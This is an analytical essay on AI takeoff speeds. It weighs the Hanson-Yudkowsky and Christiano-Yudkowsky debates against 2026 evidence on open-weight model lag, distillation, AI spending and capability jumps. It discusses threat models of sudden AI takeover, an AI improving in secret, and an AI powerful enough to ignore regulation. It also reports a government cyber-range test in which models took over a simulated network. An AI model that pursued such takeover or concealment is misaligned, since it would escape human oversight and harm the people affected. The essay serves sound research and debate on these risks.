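Hanson applied the same view to human origins, taking the research on human uniqueness to suggest that language and cultural evolution came from several modest brain improvements, without any clear difference in architecture. This fits the neuron counts, but it is awkward for him because those improvements ended with one species dominating all its relatives. Small innovations can evidently add up to an enormous advantage when competitors can't acquire them. His case against a sudden AI takeover therefore depends on innovations spreading to competitors, as well as on each one being small. He told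 AI Impacts that he could change his mind if he saw big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or important architectural differences between human and other primate brains.

In a 2023 post that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes at length, Hanson still objected that in a FOOM one venture would have to keep all the others from using its key innovation while it grew. The critic replied that a superintelligent AI could build its own highly productive economy from scratch. But as a commenter pointed out, the AI becomes superintelligent only after it has pulled ahead of its competitors, so its superintelligence can't explain how it got ahead. Another commenter defended the critic by arguing that developers have no good way to measure when a model is becoming dangerous, and that a company that did notice might carry on anyway. If it paused, impatient employees might leave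 for a less careful company and take the new design with them. This is a good reason to worry about safety, but employees taking a design to a competitor is also the sort of leak that Hanson expects.

### How fast AI innovations spread

AI companies now provide some evidence about leaks. One rough measure of how quickly abilities spread is how long open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, take to match the best closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Several other major open-weight models released since 2024 were 71 to 175 days behind.

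The research organization Epoch AI calculated an average lag of four months between open and closed AI models for early 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months, so there is little sign that the gap was closing. The lag also varies by field. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open model in October 2026 matched the cybersecurity skills of closed models from half a year earlier. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months for the same skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

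*How far behind are open models?* finds that, across 17 benchmarks, open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer estimate may be more accurate.

One way abilities spread is through distillation, in which developers train a model on answers from a stronger "teacher" model. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples for a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. They needed no access to o1's parameters or design. Yudkowsky's software companies could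 keep their code private while selling services, but a company that sells a model's answers also sells material for training a competitor.

Sources disagree about how much of China's progress came from distillation. A US official quoted by AsiaOne said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it only one factor, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does, and it doesn't remove the need for advanced computing power. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. It is therefore better for staying a few months behind the leader than for taking the lead. Innovations also spread from China to the US. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI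 labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models.

This evidence favors Hanson on the question he asked in 2008. Nothing like a species barrier separates one AI developer from another, and even companies that guard their models lose much of their lead within a year. But the evidence doesn't bear on Yudkowsky's claim that humans could not take up an AI's improvements, because it only shows AI developers copying one another. The figures also exclude models that companies keep to themselves. Outsiders can't distill a model without access to its answers, so if an AI improved in secret, its improvements would spread much less.

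The figures also come from a period when people still direct AI research and no system improves itself alone. A lag of three months matters more when progress is faster. If some measure of ability doubles every year, a leader three months ahead is about 1.2 times as capable as its follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 8 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times. Hanson himself expected the economy to grow about this fast after its next transition. Followers with AIs of their own would presumably copy faster too, but with weekly doubling they would have to cut their lag from three months to about two days to keep the leader's advantage as small as it is with yearly doubling.

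## Whether evolution's jump predicts a jump in AI

How much a three-month lead matters depends on how suddenly AI improves. People who expect sudden improvement often cite human evolution as a precedent. Christiano gave an influential reason to doubt the comparison in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", which the AI researcher Richard Ngo quotes at length in his 2020 critique, *Continuing the takeoffs debate*.

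Christiano argued that the abilities that made humans so successful have little to do with what a chimpanzee needs to survive. Natural selection was not favoring chimpanzees that were better at designing technology, doing science or building up culture, so simple changes that would have greatly improved those abilities could go unused for millions of years. Natural selection also doesn't favor traits because they will help distant descendants. And it acts on individuals, who gain almost nothing by passing knowledge to the next generation, even when their group gains enormously. When circumstances changed and selection began to favor these abilities, they could improve very quickly.

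As an invented example, suppose 20 simple changes would each make a primate 25 percent better at making tools. Together they would make it about 87 times better. If natural selection doesn't favor toolmaking for five million years, and then all 20 changes spread within 200,000 years, toolmaking ability appears to explode. A breeder who had selected for toolmaking from the start might have found one change every 250,000 years and reached the same ability without a jump.

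Christiano argued that AI developers resemble the breeder because they want useful systems all along, so he expected usefulness to rise fairly smoothly. Before anyone built an incredibly powerful AI, someone would build a slightly worse one that would already be transforming the world.

Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, while at the recent rate of 3 to 4 percent it takes around 20 years. Even his "slow" takeoff would therefore be far faster than any growth the world economy has seen. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast one.

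### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reaches a similar view of the human case. It argues that humans were probably not disproportionately better than earlier hominids at what evolution was selecting for, which was short-term physical and social success. In that case, someone who deliberately optimized for humanlike achievement could probably make an agent with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was humanlike but somewhat less capable. The paper also suggests that the human advantage might come more from groups sharing ideas through language than from individual intelligence. It finds no argument that raises the chance of a large discontinuity in AI above the "extremely low base rate" for all technologies.

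They also explained why things people care about should improve smoothly even when nature contains a threshold. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 meters a second. Manufacturers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but the gun would also cost much more, so value for money would hardly change.

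AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 technological trends to estimate the base rate of sudden jumps. Twelve contained at least one clear jump worth a century or more of earlier progress. The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the share among all trends is probably lower. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) put the rate of such jumps at about 0.1 percent per trend per year, which would mean a 5 percent chance over 50 years. But the jumps accounted for about 14 percent of the progress in an average trend, and Grace concluded that they were more common than she had previously thought.

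Of 16 trends in single features of products, such as the size of ships, 11 had a jump of a century or more, although not all of these were clear breaks from the earlier trend. None of the six trends that measured how well a product did its main job had such a jump. Christiano's argument implies this pattern, though six trends are not many.

One weakness of using this record to forecast AI is that AI Impacts' examples all come from human engineers, just as the Skeptic's all came from natural selection. The base rate is a reasonable guide while people do the research, but it is much less reliable if AIs take over most of it.

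### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the essay online on 14 September 2021, after Yudkowsky had gone through it section by section. Yudkowsky's main reply was that the human case is evidence about minds in general, whatever evolution was selecting for. Natural selection doesn't add many genes at a time, yet humans can do many things that chimpanzees can't, from chemistry to spaceflight. He concluded that a fairly small change to a chimpanzee's design must be able to add all those abilities at once. A brain that evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting other humans was general enough to build a nuclear plant.

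Yudkowsky argued that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the "brain tech" that humans have but less than 10 percent of the impact. He saw the same pattern in business, where no earlier company with 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas now has 10 percent of Amazon's market value. So even if every powerful AI has a predecessor that is nearly the same on the inside, that predecessor could have a much smaller effect on the world.

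Yudkowsky also accused Christiano of assuming in his essay that progress is smooth by default, instead of showing it, and of finding a reason to set aside each exception. Yudkowsky's own list of exceptions included nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' airplane, AlphaGo, and AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system that predicted the shapes of proteins far better than specialists had expected. The charge is partly fair, since explaining why evolution jumped does not by itself show that engineering won't. But a list of famous breakthroughs is weak evidence too, because it isn't a representative sample, and AI Impacts' survey supports the default of smooth progress more than Yudkowsky allowed.

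In the same reply he conceded that evolution had not been optimizing either species for generality, and that humans "just wandered into" it. He accepted that generality should therefore follow a somewhat different curve when people aim for it, as they were already doing with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. He found it very plausible that AI would first become general while still weaker than a human, but he denied that this would give people much time. Once developers had such an AI, they could give it 100 times as much computing power, and nothing in Christiano's argument implied that the next stage would take years.

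Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed less about chimpanzees than the tone of their exchange suggests. Christiano's explanation of the human jump requires that small changes can have enormous effects. But he doubted that AI developers would leave such changes unused for long, so the human case can't settle the dispute by showing that they exist.

Yudkowsky had a better argument on that narrower point. Christiano's view requires investors to find every promising path early, so that nobody can put $1 billion into the crucial one before anyone else has spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky thought technology rarely works this way. Companies were investing billions in better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no other team of about 15 people with comparable computing power was trying to build anything like it. Christiano replied that AlphaGo came from a large laboratory moving into a field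 where individual programmers had held the records, and that the jump equalled only a few years of progress. He expected such opportunities to disappear as spending grew.

### When one process overtakes another

Christiano then asked why AI would overtake human researchers only once it was doubling its abilities every ten seconds, rather than every year. He compared this to predicting that culture would be infinitely fast when it overtook evolution. The natural prediction, he argued, was that culture would take the lead when it became as fast as evolution. Yudkowsky asked exactly when in hominid history that had happened, and doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress either.

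An invented example illustrates Christiano's point. Suppose human researchers make progress at a speed of 1, while AIs initially add 1/16 and double their contribution every six months. The AIs catch up with the humans after two years. Everyone has warning before then, because research is 25 percent faster after one year than it would be with humans alone, and 50 percent faster after eighteen months. It is three times as fast after two and a half years, and five times as fast after three.

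The logic is sound, but the warning depends on the six-month doubling time. If the AIs' contribution doubled every week, going from 1/16 to equality would take four weeks. Yudkowsky made a similar point about people, who went from mediocre at improving their own ways of thinking to building the first AI systems in about 10,000 years, a long time for a person but a very short one for evolution. The earliest evidence of cumulative culture is likewise spread over some 600,000 years, so culture may have overtaken evolution too gradually for any hominid to notice, yet very quickly on an evolutionary timescale.

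### What developers might overlook

Ngo thought Christiano's argument depended on two claims. He gave a 50 percent chance that simple changes could have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. A commenter pointed out that, if the claims are independent, the chance that both are true is only 15 percent, so Ngo should have been about 85 percent confident that the argument fails. Ngo replied that he had moved only slightly toward expecting a fast takeoff, because a debate this detailed leaves out most of what matters.

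His doubt about chimpanzees was that culture may be of little use to an animal until its other abilities are nearly human. He gave a 40 percent chance that this best explains why other species lack culture, partly because a small gain in copying accuracy can make culture much more valuable. In that case, the jump came from how abilities depend on one another, and a breeder would have seen the jump too. He gave 45 percent to Christiano's kind of explanation, that evolution did not select for culture directly, and 15 percent to culture being too complex for other species to acquire.

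Ngo worried that developers might look in the wrong places for years. AI researchers had once largely dismissed neural networks, the technology behind today's systems, after a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. Computing power keeps growing in the meantime, so a late discovery can produce a larger jump. If the missing idea is a way to make many computers work together on one problem, a laboratory that finds it with 10 computers gains at most tenfold, but one that finds it later, with 1,000, might gain a thousandfold. Ngo also worried that developers can't specify everything they want. They may train an AI on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that broader skills follow, much as brains that evolved for other reasons turned out to be capable of science.

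Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied in the discussion under *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that Ngo had misidentified the difference between evolution and developers, which lies in what each selects for rather than how skillful each is. Even if developers were as clumsy as evolution, Shah would still expect smooth progress as long as they kept judging AIs by their usefulness. He compared the human case to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra and learns it very fast. The student's skill at algebra jumps while their physics improves steadily, but nobody would say the student had overlooked algebra, because they hadn't been trying to learn it. Shah added that greater skill might cause more jumps, because people need deep understanding to find something like nuclear weapons.

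Shah was right about why the human case is weak evidence. A jump in a trait that wasn't being selected for is a poor guide to progress on things people are working hard to improve. But selection can only choose among designs that someone has tried. If no developer has an important idea for ten years, demand for useful AI won't produce it, and the gains will arrive together when someone thinks of it. So Ngo's worry about oversights still holds, though it no longer depends much on the comparison with chimpanzees.

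### The 2021 predictions and what happened

In their 2021 exchange, Christiano predicted a series of "crappy coding assistants", each a little better than the last, that would greatly speed up programming before anything more dramatic happened. He guessed that Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, would soon earn less than $10 million a year and then double its income every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or took a massive leap within two.

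Christiano also expected investment to grow. He estimated that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and he was betting on "something more like trillions", with revenues probably also in the trillions. Yudkowsky called this combination "pretty darn prohibited" on his own view.

Spending has largely matched Christiano's forecast. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, and expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the figure for five companies at up to $828 billion. The four companies' lifetime total has passed $2 trillion. Much of that is unrelated to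 AI, but *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) puts the AI part alone above $1 trillion. The match with Christiano's forecast is loose, because this money went mostly to data centers and he was talking about research and development. The revenue half of his forecast is further from being met. According to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026), investors are still watching for when the spending will begin to generate returns.

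Christiano had said that he would move toward Yudkowsky's view if research spending ever went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. By Fitzgerald's figures, the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, so their spending has roughly tripled in two years. That growth of about 70 percent a year is extremely fast, but well short of the tenfold increase Christiano described.

Coding assistants have also become steadily more important. Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet" (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. The company saw no significant acceleration in its own AI progress.

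None of this refutes Yudkowsky, who said in 2021 that a trillion dollars could flow into AI research and the decisive system could still be a strange prototype off to one side. He also expected regulation and bureaucracy to keep world output near its usual trend until an AI was powerful enough to ignore them. If he is right, Christiano's four-year doubling never comes, but nobody could confirm that until it was too late to matter. Christiano objected that a view that yields so few predictions in advance should not get credit whenever events surprise people. Yudkowsky did say he would agree that things were starting to go as Christiano had said if AI visibly pushed world growth to 10 percent in a year, which hasn't happened so far.

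### A steady index and a sudden success

Google DeepMind's October 2026 account also describes an internal index of AI capabilities that had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and investment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported what looks like a very different pattern in "GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date" (1 December 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had never taken over the institute's hardest simulated company network, but the next generation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, but the change between generations is still striking.

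Both results can be true because a long task multiplies small differences. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps, and the model must get every one right.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 50 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

An index built from single steps would rise from 90 to 99.9 and look almost flat near the end, while success in the full attack went from nearly impossible to nearly certain. In a real attack, a model can go back and try another route, but the effect is similar. A jump in any one test will also be hard to see in an index that averages many tests.

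Airplanes once did the same thing. The Wright brothers' first airplane flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, but it could go only a few hundred feet. Grace points out that if it had been able to cross the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ocean liners. Airplanes gained speed and range gradually, but when one finally had the range to cross nonstop in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. The record for crossing the ocean jumped by centuries' worth of progress.

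The institute's result therefore supports Yudkowsky's claim that two systems can be similar in design but very different in effect. It is weaker evidence of a general jump, because any hard test that a model either passes or fails will show a sudden change when models start to pass. The number of unrelated tests that models start to pass at once would be better evidence. If the thresholds that matter are spread out, steady technical progress will cross a few each year, and the total effect on the world will look much as Christiano expected. If many are close together, the same progress will cross them almost simultaneously, which is what Yudkowsky thinks happened to the hominids.
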